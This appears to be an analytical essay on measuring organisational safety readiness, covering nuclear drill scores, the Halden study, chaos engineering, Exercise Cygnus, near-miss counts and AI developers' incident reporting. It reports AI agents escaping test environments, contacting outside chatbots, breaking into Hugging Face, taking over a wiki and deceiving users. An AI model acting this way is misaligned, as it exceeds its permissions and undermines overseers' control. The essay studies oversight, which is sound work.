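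Industry officials told GAO that the green scores reflected good performance, and plant managers said they often acted well before a score reached the threshold. They may be right, as the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. But that figure measures how often such events happen, and staff could still respond badly when one does.

The threshold is also lenient. The NRC based it on inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, and assumed that staff had succeeded wherever inspectors reported no problem. That gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. The agency then subtracted one standard deviation, which it calculated as the square root of the success rate, or 9.7 percentage points, and rounded the result up to 90%. It conceded that this method might not be rigorous. The standard formula gives a standard deviation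 of only 1.7 points for 120 independent opportunities. A plant whose staff failed twice as often as average would still score green in about nine out of ten two-year periods.

In 2026 the NRC decided that its inspectors would evaluate drills every two years instead of every year, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC staff had argued that inspections in this area were not finding significant problems. That justifies fewer evaluations only if the drills are hard enough to expose problems, which a decade of green scores can't establish. Inspectors will still watch each plant's main exercise every two years and, under a procedure the NRC (2026) issued in July, observe how the plant criticises its own performance afterwards.

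An AI developer could easily borrow the method of splitting each drill into several timed decisions. Engineers might have to rate the severity of an incident, page the right person and order the right containment measure, each by a deadline. This provides more data per drill, though less than the same number of independent decisions would, because one early misunderstanding can cause several failures. The developer would have less reason to borrow the 90% threshold.

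Most of the NRC's scored opportunities test whether staff apply known rules quickly and correctly. A 2023 industry draft, available from the NRC, proposed also scoring whether staff could improvise a repair in time when their procedures were not enough. A plant would have kept its green rating if it failed no more than one objective in two years. This proposal may be the closest the industry has come to scoring a response to the unforeseen, but the current indicators include nothing like it.

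### Predicted and actual failures at Halden

Drill scores also depend on who chooses the emergency. Specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA) estimate how likely operators are to fail at a given task, and plants use the estimates in their risk calculations. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams of specialists predicted how licensed crews would perform in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews then faced the emergencies without knowing in advance what they would be. The researchers who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and those who assessed the predictions did not see the crews' results until their assessments were finished.

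Each crew faced an easy and a hard version of two emergencies. In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, where hot radioactive water heats clean water to make steam. The crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version, so a plant that rehearsed only that version would have recorded no failures. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally identify the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 did not isolate the generator in the time allowed.

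In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, and in the hard version two of the three level gauges gave false readings. Crews had enough time to start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry. But some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the level readings, even though a display showed the trend.

The specialists' predictions varied greatly, and several were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult but still gave it a low probability of failure. No method was consistently cautious, so a plant can't guarantee cautious estimates by its choice of method. The crews also worked through the same procedures in quite different ways, although many specialists assume that detailed procedures make crews behave alike.

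The predictions were too pessimistic about recovery. Most teams assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling would probably miss the next one too. But every crew that let the generators run dry still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. As the situation changed, the crews got new information and better prompts from their procedures. An assessor who stops a drill at the first mistake would not see such recoveries.

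Fourteen crews are too few to estimate failure rates precisely. Seven failures out of 14 are consistent with a true rate from 23% to 77%, and even zero failures are consistent with a rate as high as 19%. The study also did not compare several teams using the same method, so it could not show how much the predictions depended on the specialists and how much on their methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in the United States to confirm and extend the results.

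These specialists were predicting the behaviour of trained crews using written procedures on a well-understood type of reactor. Forecasts of how an AI incident team would handle a new model deserve less trust. A developer could instead repeat the Halden comparison by running the same drill with two groups of engineers, after silently stopping one group's monitoring dashboard from updating. The difference between their results would show how much the response depends on the dashboard.

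### Breaking software on purpose

Software companies can go beyond simulators and break part of the real system. Around 2010 engineers at Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to deal with the consequences. They later rehearsed losing a whole region of Amazon's data centres, where Netflix rents servers. When one region had a serious outage in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the rehearsals, though nobody knows how it would have fared without them.

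In 2016 Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix described how to run such a test as an experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start each second, and predict that it will stay the same when they cause a fault. They then compare customers exposed to the fault with a control group. This is good evidence that the service can withstand that fault, but the experiment mainly tests the machines.

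Google's disaster recovery tests, which began in 2006, are more useful for judging an organisation. Kripa Krishnan, who ran them, explained in 2012 that the organisers break live systems and bar some leaders and experts from helping. In one test, a data centre had to run on its backup generators and needed more diesel. The staff did not know that Google had a process for approving emergency spending, and one employee offered to pay with a personal credit card.

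Another of Google's tests caused a real emergency. To find out which services had hidden dependencies on a test database, engineers blocked access to that database, one of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but their planned method failed, and they had to use another to restore access within the hour. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* reports that nobody had tested the planned method. It also reports that the responders did not follow an incident procedure introduced a few weeks earlier, because word of it had not spread properly. A discussion around a table would probably have missed both problems, since everyone would have assumed that the undo method worked.

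The same book describes Chubby, a shared service that failed so rarely that other teams came to rely on it as if it never would. Its rare failures therefore caused widespread trouble, so Google's engineers began to switch it off deliberately in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. AI developers have a similar reason to pause an internal model occasionally. If the incident team needs that model to search logs, it would be much better to discover this during a planned pause than during an emergency.

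Fault injection is useful when nobody can list every failure, because engineers can remove a component without imagining why it might fail. This still misses failures in which every component keeps running but does the wrong thing. The tests can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power its pumps. Netflix limits the danger by exposing only a small share of customers to many of its faults and stopping the experiment if service suffers. A developer can usually test its response to a broken alert or an absent manager safely on the live system, but it should test its containment of a dangerous model only in isolation.

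### Exercise Cygnus

Finding a fault reduces risk only if somebody then fixes it. In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with such a pandemic, and raised doubts about whether social care could take in large numbers of hospital patients. It made 22 recommendations. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed eight of them.

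The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined this history in its first report, in July 2024, and found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn staff away from pandemic planning. The people involved did not dispute the exercise's findings, but they had other urgent work and nobody made them finish the pandemic planning.

The Inquiry also found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although an international index had ranked it second in the world for preparedness in 2019. The national strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza. It assumed the disease would inevitably spread and dealt mostly with treating the sick and managing the dead. The government therefore had no developed plan for mass testing or restricting movement when a coronavirus arrived. Cygnus could not easily have exposed this gap, because its scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak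 and participants never had to decide whether to try to stop the disease at the start.

The UK government had held a smaller exercise, Alice, in February 2016, on an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment, all of which became urgent four years later, but officials did not use those lessons to build a national capability.

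The lessons from Cygnus about staff and capacity applied more widely than the medical plan did. Extra capacity in social care would have been useful in both an influenza pandemic and Covid-19, though nobody can say how many lives the work that was not done would have saved. Similarly, an AI developer that rehearses the theft of a model might learn things about paging and authority that also apply when a model misbehaves. It would learn little about detection if the drill began with someone announcing the theft.

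The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six. An assessor can check a developer's follow-up in a similar way, by asking for the faults found in its last few drills and checking how many still exist. A successful repeat of the part of the drill that failed is better evidence of a repair than a log entry marked "closed".

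### Announced, unannounced and open-ended drills

People who know a drill is coming can read the manual the night before, charge their phones and make sure the best engineer is on duty. An announced drill therefore shows roughly the best they can do. It is the right choice for teaching a new procedure or coordinating many organisations, as in Cygnus. People who fail an announced drill would probably fail in a real emergency too, but passing one is much weaker evidence that they would succeed.

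In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded promptly and correctly when problems such as a stall arose in the way they knew from training. When the same problems came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and much more varied. The pilots had the skills, but the usual tests did not show whether they could recognise when to use them.

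An unannounced drill also tests whether staff recognise the problem. In 2015 and 2016 health officials in New York sent actors to the emergency departments of 49 hospitals, where they described symptoms and recent travel that suggested measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome. Staff gave the patient a mask and moved them to isolation in 78% of the 95 visits. The median time to isolation was eight and a half minutes, but the longest was nearly an hour. This comes close to directly measuring how reliably the process works when it is needed, at least for diseases that hospitals had been told to look out for.

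People can mistake an unannounced drill for a real emergency. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill at a change of shift. The recorded message contained the word "exercise" but also said it was not a drill. An employee thought the threat was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency had no correction prepared, and it took 38 minutes to send a second message saying there was no missile. Anyone running an unannounced drill should have a way to end it at once and make sure that a few people on every shift know about it.

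Open-ended drills have no fixed script. Participants start with a few odd symptoms, and the organisers decide what happens next based on how the participants respond. These drills test whether people can make sense of something new, but they are harder to score because there may be no single right answer. Organisers can still record how long it took someone to admit that they did not understand the problem, whom the team called, and whether it chose reversible measures. Two observers should score each drill separately. If they often disagree, the scores are weak evidence about the team.

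Even an announced drill can contain surprises. American rules require nuclear plants to vary their drill scenarios enough that staff aren't just responding to a sequence they have learned to expect. A small experiment suggests that variety also helps people learn. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots unpredictable and varied simulator training, while ten others practised the same skills in a predictable way. The first group did better when both groups later faced a new, surprising problem.

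In a drill for an AI incident team, the organisers could remove the most experienced engineer halfway through, or give the team a plausible but wrong explanation early on. Some alerts should turn out to be harmless, because a team that expects every drill to be a disaster can score well by shutting everything down. The organisers should also report first attempts separately, since a repeated scenario no longer tests how the team responds to the unforeseen.

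Who writes the drill also matters. In the security drills at American nuclear plants, mock attackers try to reach vital equipment. The NRC has run these drills itself, but plants may now write the detailed scenario. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC will still choose the targets, the routes and the attackers' capabilities, and will review what the plant writes. By 2028 plants will run the drills entirely themselves and the NRC will only observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant staff know their weak points better than any outsider, but they have a reason to avoid testing them. AI developers that design their own drills have the same conflict of interest.

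### Exercises for AI emergencies

Published results from drills about an AI model acting out of control are scarce. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two discussion exercises with AI companies in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025, but these dealt with cyberattacks and security flaws involving AI systems. The research organisation RAND came closer to such a drill in 2025 with a game called Robot Insurgency, in which players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a destructive cyberattack while unsure who or what was behind it. A game like this can show which questions leaders will ask and which facts they will lack, but it does not test whether a developer's engineers could find and stop an out-of-control model.

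Plans are more common than drills. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets out degrees of lost control and steps that governments can take to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) builds on the emergency system that China has developed since the early 2000s. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) matches three classes of severity to sets of scenarios, and notes that very little earlier work deals with what to do once a system is outside human control. Only a rehearsal could show whether people can carry out these proposals.

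In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha considers emergencies that no single company can handle. Developers, cloud providers and governments may not discuss their responses with each other until a crisis has begun. Mengesha proposes that each of them register what it would do in a set of scenarios, and that a public authority check the plans against each other for gaps and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. One suggested scenario is a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but failed to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. This would suit an open-ended drill, because the participants would have to agree on what was happening before they could choose a plan.

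Mengesha would reward good plans, for example with easier access to government contracts. That might overcome companies' reluctance to commit themselves, but it could also reproduce the nuclear industry's problem that almost everyone passes. Companies would have a reason to favour scenarios they already handle well. The independent panel Mengesha proposes to choose the scenarios would help, particularly if it kept some of them secret until the day of the drill.

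During a two-week pause in training some of its latest models, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses. This tests containment, but not necessarily whether the right people hear of a breach and act on it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk. A requirement is easiest to drill when it includes a deadline. For example, a developer could set a rule that if a process triggers an alert and nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes, the process stops.

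Engineers could test a rule for stopping a process by planting harmless alerts at random times, including nights and holidays, and recording whether the process stopped on time. They would also need to plant some alerts that staff should clear, because people who are tired of interruptions may start clearing everything. A hundred correct stops in a row would put the failure rate below about 3% for alerts like those tested. The developer could publish the number of tests and failures, and the response times, without revealing how its containment works.

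## Incident records, response times and staff reports

An organisation can also learn about its safety processes from records of everyday work. These usually include the times when alerts went off, staff reported odd events and engineers fixed things. They can include problems that no organiser of a drill would have thought of, but any figures drawn from them depend on what people choose to log.

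### Near misses

The number of near misses on file depends on how many occurred and what share of them staff reported. If the number doubles in a year, twice as many may have occurred, or staff may have become twice as likely to report them. If a manager responds by demanding fewer near misses, staff will probably report fewer, whether or not fewer occur.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls from American pilots and air traffic controllers. Someone who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. The collection is now enormous, but NASA warns against using it to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

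The severity of reports helps show whether a rise in their number reflects more openness or more danger. When staff become more open, trivial reports usually grow fastest, because serious events were always hard to keep quiet. If serious near misses are growing just as fast as trivial ones, the danger has probably increased. It also helps to know who noticed each event first. A developer whose staff report most problems themselves is in a better position than one that hears about them from customers or journalists, even if both have the same number of reports on file.

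The most useful check is a second search that doesn't depend on staff reports. Suppose staff at an AI developer report 40 near misses in a year. Another team, which hasn't seen those reports, searches a random sample of the logs and finds 30 near misses, of which staff had reported 12, or 40%. If that share holds generally, there were about 100 near misses that year. The next year, staff report 90 near misses and the searchers find 36, of which staff had reported 27, or 75%. That suggests about 120 near misses. The number of reports has more than doubled, but the estimated number of near misses has risen by only a fifth, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in the share reported is much less likely to be due to chance.

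The estimate will be too low if some near misses are hard for everyone to notice, which is likely when a model does something new. Even so, the comparison can show that most incidents go unreported. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues searched 795 patient records from three American hospitals for clues that something had gone wrong. They found 354 cases of harm, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. The US health department's inspectors estimated in 2012 that hospital staff reported 14% of the harm done to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting.

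An AI developer's staff may also struggle to decide what to report, since nobody has settled what counts as a near miss for a model. A broad rule, such as reporting anything nobody on the shift can explain, would bring in more reports of unforeseen problems. It would also bring in many reports of events that turn out not to matter, and somebody needs time to read them all.

Near misses are also worth collecting because an assessor can check what the organisation changed in response, even without knowing how many near misses went unreported. After OpenAI paused its long-task model in 2026, it turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

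### Counts of AI incidents

The best-known collection of AI near misses is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The catalogue lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception.

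The catalogue can't show which developer has the worst models. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Three came from OpenAI, and none from Google or Meta. The simpler explanation for this imbalance is that Anthropic published more detail, though its models may misbehave more. Another 18 cases came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 examples of cheating. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

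METR also reports that none of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a much larger number. The figure comes from unnamed sources and combines successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests in which staff were trying to provoke the model. It also has no denominator. Anthropic and others carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and a 5% incident rate over 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.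 At the same rate, a developer that doubled its testing out of caution would also double its incident count.

Dividing incidents by the number of runs helps, but only if the runs are comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Mills, but the model could not complete the task in those tests without escaping, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work. The runs also need to be of similar length. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each action, a run of 100 actions will include misbehaviour about 1% of the time, and a run of 5,000 actions about 39% of the time. A developer that moves to longer tasks will therefore see its rate per run rise sharply even if the model is no more likely to misbehave at each action.

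Incident counts can also rise because the public is paying more attention. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, which identified 698 incidents related to scheming. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. If reports grow in proportion to discussion, dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough correction, and incidents still rose about 2.9-fold. But people were probably also giving agents more work, and without knowing how much more, we can't tell whether a typical agent had become more dangerous.

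### Response times

Records are more informative about what happened after somebody noticed a problem. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to the first alert or human suspicion. Time to escalate runs from then until the warning reaches someone who can act on it, and time to contain runs from that point until the harm stops. People have to reconstruct from logs when the harmful behaviour started, which they can only do for failures they eventually find.

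On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got out of its test environment and contacted a public chatbot. The clock times in the table come from Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026).

| Event | Clock time | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The model received its first reply from outside | 9:50 | |
| The monitor raised its highest alert | 10:02 | 12 minutes |
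| A reviewer saw the alert | 10:05 | 3 minutes |
| Staff stopped the run by hand | 12:34 | 2 hours 29 minutes |

A developer that required someone to see the warning within fifteen minutes and contain the problem within an hour would have barely met the first deadline and badly missed the second. About 91% of the total time passed after a person had seen the alert. The automatic stop had failed, which OpenAI says left people confused about whether to end the run. The published times don't include when the warning reached someone who could make that decision. An outsider would need that timestamp to tell how much of the delay was due to escalation and how much to indecision.

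Many companies summarise their incident records in one figure, the average time to repair. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested that figure in 2021 using incident records from three internet companies. He split each company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the averages, repeating this many times. Even with this improvement, the shortened group's average was no lower than the other group's in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, which had far more incidents than the others.

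Average repair times are unreliable because a few incidents last much longer than the rest. Suppose the standard deviation of repair times is twice the mean, which is roughly what Davidovič's results imply for two of the companies. If a company cuts repair times by 10% and compares 50 incidents from before the change with 50 from after, the average has about a 40% chance of rising. The company would need about 6,000 incidents in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only 20 incidents a year, even if staff halved every repair time, the average would still have roughly a one in seven chance of being higher than the year before.

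The average length of an incident can also rise because a company has prevented some incidents. A company with 80 ten-minute incidents and 20 five-hour incidents a year has an average of 68 minutes. If its engineers prevent all the ten-minute incidents, the average rises to five hours, even though the company spends less total time on incidents.

A better record lists every incident, with a separate time for each step, and gives the share of incidents that met each deadline. It also counts incidents that are still open or have no known start time, which an average usually leaves out. An assessor would then review the slowest cases one by one, because serious harm often occurs during long delays. The longest delay is a poor measure of progress, though, because it tends to be longer in years with more incidents.

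AI developers can take a long time to detect and disclose incidents, and an average response time can hide this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. If 19 other incidents had each taken 12 minutes to detect, averaging them with a one-week case would give about 8.6 hours, which is far from the time any of the 20 took. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that after another breach, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government agency affected. Judging that delay requires knowing how many of the 84 days passed before OpenAI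 itself found out.

### Hospitals that counted serious events

Some hospitals have tried to become high-reliability organisations and used their own incident records to measure the result. In 2012 Stephen Muething and colleagues described a programme at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that included training in error prevention, new ways of reviewing serious events and more safety work by managers. The rate of serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. A year later Richard Brilli and colleagues reported a larger fall at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, from 1.15 to 0.19. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay on applying this research to AI, describes a hospital programme after which serious safety events dropped to zero over nine years.

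Falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. At Cincinnati, the average gap between events grew from about 19 days to 55, so the number of events fell from roughly 19 a year to seven. A single year without events at a small hospital would be much weaker evidence.

The definition of an event is a bigger worry. In the programme that reached zero, an event counted only if care had deviated from the accepted standard, the deviation had reached the patient, and the harm was more than minor or minimal and temporary. Someone also had to report the event, and a risk specialist had to judge it a possible hazard and ask the chief medical officer for an investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly told nurses, who filled in the form.

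Each of those people can make the count fall. Suppose a serious event is recorded only if three people pass it on, and each passes on 90% of the cases they see. The hospital will record 73% of its serious events. If all three become stricter and pass on 70%, it will record 34%, and serious events will appear to have fallen by more than half. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who have worked hard on a programme may sincerely come to see more complications as unavoidable.

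None of these programmes had a comparison group, so general improvements in medicine could explain part of the fall. The Ohio hospital has stronger evidence because Brilli and colleagues also looked at deaths, which are much harder to redefine. Mortality fell from 1.0% to 0.75% of patients, although the patients had not become less sick. This makes a real improvement in care more believable, but it doesn't show that the high-reliability programme caused it.

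The essay's author doubted the fall to zero, and also doubted that the lessons would carry over to AI research, where people learn of their mistakes more slowly than in hospitals. An AI developer could avoid part of the measurement problem by having outside reviewers classify a sample of its old incidents each year, with the dates hidden. If the reviewers classify more of the recent cases as serious than the company did, its standards have probably slipped.

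### Asking the staff

Surveys can reach staff who never file a report. They can measure safety climate, which is how much staff say their organisation values safety. Staff typically answer questions about whether managers act on hazards or put deadlines first. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 32 studies, Sharon Clarke found a correlation of about −0.22 between safety climate and accidents. The relationship is real but weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone in the lower half for climate would have about a 57% chance of being in the worse half for accidents.

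Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies in 2009 and found that a group's shared safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents than anything else they examined. One worker's opinion may reflect a bad week or an unpopular boss, and averaging across a team removes some of that effect. An assessor should therefore compare teams, since a company-wide average could hide one incident team that no longer trusts its managers.

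The direction of cause is harder to establish. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured injuries before the survey from those that measured them afterwards. Past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to conclude that safety is not a priority. Climate also predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Some questionnaires made the relationship look stronger than it was by including questions that were not really about climate.

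A low score after a bad accident therefore partly reflects the accident. A survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026 would surely have picked up feelings about the Hugging Face breach, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as a forecast. The more dangerous error is to be reassured by a high score, which a developer may get only because it has never had a serious incident. Beus and colleagues found that the most dependable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety, so an assessor with room for only a few questions should probably ask about that.

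In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe published a nine-item scale that asks about behaviour on hospital wards, based on the five attributes of high-reliability organisations. Nurses rate, for example, how often colleagues on their ward discuss what could go wrong, talk over how they might have prevented an error, and pool their expertise in a crisis. Vogus and Sutcliffe gave the scale to 1,685 nurses on 125 wards in 13 hospitals. Wards with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls.

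The wards reported those errors themselves, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller than it appeared. More open wards tend to report more errors, which could hide some of the benefit. But nurses who like to present their ward well might give it high scores and also leave errors out of the file, which would exaggerate the benefit. Comparing the reports with errors that outsiders found in patient records would help to separate these possibilities.

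Most of the nine items would make sense to an AI incident team with little rewording. But like the trials of hospital emergency teams, these surveys dealt with familiar problems, so nobody has shown that teams with high scores cope better when a model does something new. A developer could find out more by giving its teams the survey a month before an unannounced drill and checking whether the scores predicted how well the teams performed.

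### Reporting schemes and legal deadlines

In September 2026 OpenAI set up a scheme for recording and publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. It published six incident reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than they should have been.

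Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident and ask for it to become public, but safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a slow track with no fixed deadline. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. OpenAI could therefore meet all its targets and still take a year to explain its worst incident. An assessor should ask how many cases are on the slow track and how old the oldest one is.

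The scheme should make it easier for one engineer's worry to reach the right people, but it does not ensure that the public hears about it. OpenAI officials knew in the spring that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. They chose not to disclose the takeover, on the grounds that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. CNA also notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. After the wiki episode, some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough (Fortune, 2026).

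Incidents that a journalist or another company reports first provide a rough test of the scheme. For each one, OpenAI could state whether its own staff had already flagged it and, if so, when. If staff had usually flagged these incidents, detection and escalation are working and any remaining problem is in the decision to publish. Otherwise, more reports on the website would offer little reassurance.

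Two American states also set deadlines by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company detects and investigates such incidents and reports them to outsiders.

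In both states, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. A company that takes a week to discover that its own agents have hacked somebody can still report on time, and a company with poor monitoring will have fewer deadlines to meet. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most of METR's 44 cases would probably fall outside it. A perfect record of meeting legal deadlines therefore shows only that a developer promptly reports the incidents it knows about, unless it also publishes how long each incident went unnoticed.

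### Whether staff can speak up

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), two OpenAI employees told top executives months before the July breach that monitoring during tests was inadequate, and the executives answered that testing had to go ahead quickly.

OpenAI's written protections for staff are good. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith and tells managers to escalate concerns promptly. It has also run a 24-hour anonymous line since April 2024. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the revised policy because it makes AI safety a separate category with its own reviewers, but could not tell whether the subject experts involved would come from outside the company. Such a policy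 is hard for an assessor to test, because the promise of protection matters most when the company has a reason to break it.

The dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, may be such a case. OpenAI said in October 2026 that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

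The three fired researchers gave a different account in statements reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that colleagues would now fear being fired next. The three also wrote a letter saying that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News'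 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's history, and that current staff had said nothing. Their silence is weak evidence either way. An independent reviewer could get further by reading the investigation file and checking whether a written rule specified what Korbak could share with METR. A clear rule would make OpenAI's account more plausible. If staff had to guess, the next person in that job will probably be more cautious and tell outside investigators less.

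David Robinson, who resigned the same month, made a broader complaint. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its main safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wrote in *The Atlantic*, "The time for trial and error is over." In his view, OpenAI's approach began with optimism about solving problems as they arose, and the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

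People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and one essay can't show how common Robinson's view is. But Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI and had less reason to agree, lent it some support. In a reply reproduced by the blogger thezvi, he called the core of the critique correct, agreeing that AI safety work has not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. Anyone with access to staff records could easily check whether OpenAI employed such people.

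OpenAI could measure whether the dismissals discouraged people from reporting, whatever the reason for the dismissals. It would need to take incidents that its monitors or outsiders found independently, and compare the share that staff also flagged before October with the share afterwards. If the share fell from 60% to 40%, about 100 incidents from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The raw number of reports would be an unreliable measure because the summer's incidents had already made everyone more alert.

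## What accident investigations show

Counts of incidents and reports rarely show why someone who saw a problem let it pass. Investigators can sometimes find out, because after a serious enough accident they can read the emails and question the people who wrote them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used such records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had argued against it the night before. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

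### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to stay on schedule. The trouble began after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings. The engineers studied the erosion, calculated that the ring could have survived much more, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk, partly because there was a second ring behind the first. When later flights came back with worse erosion, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve.

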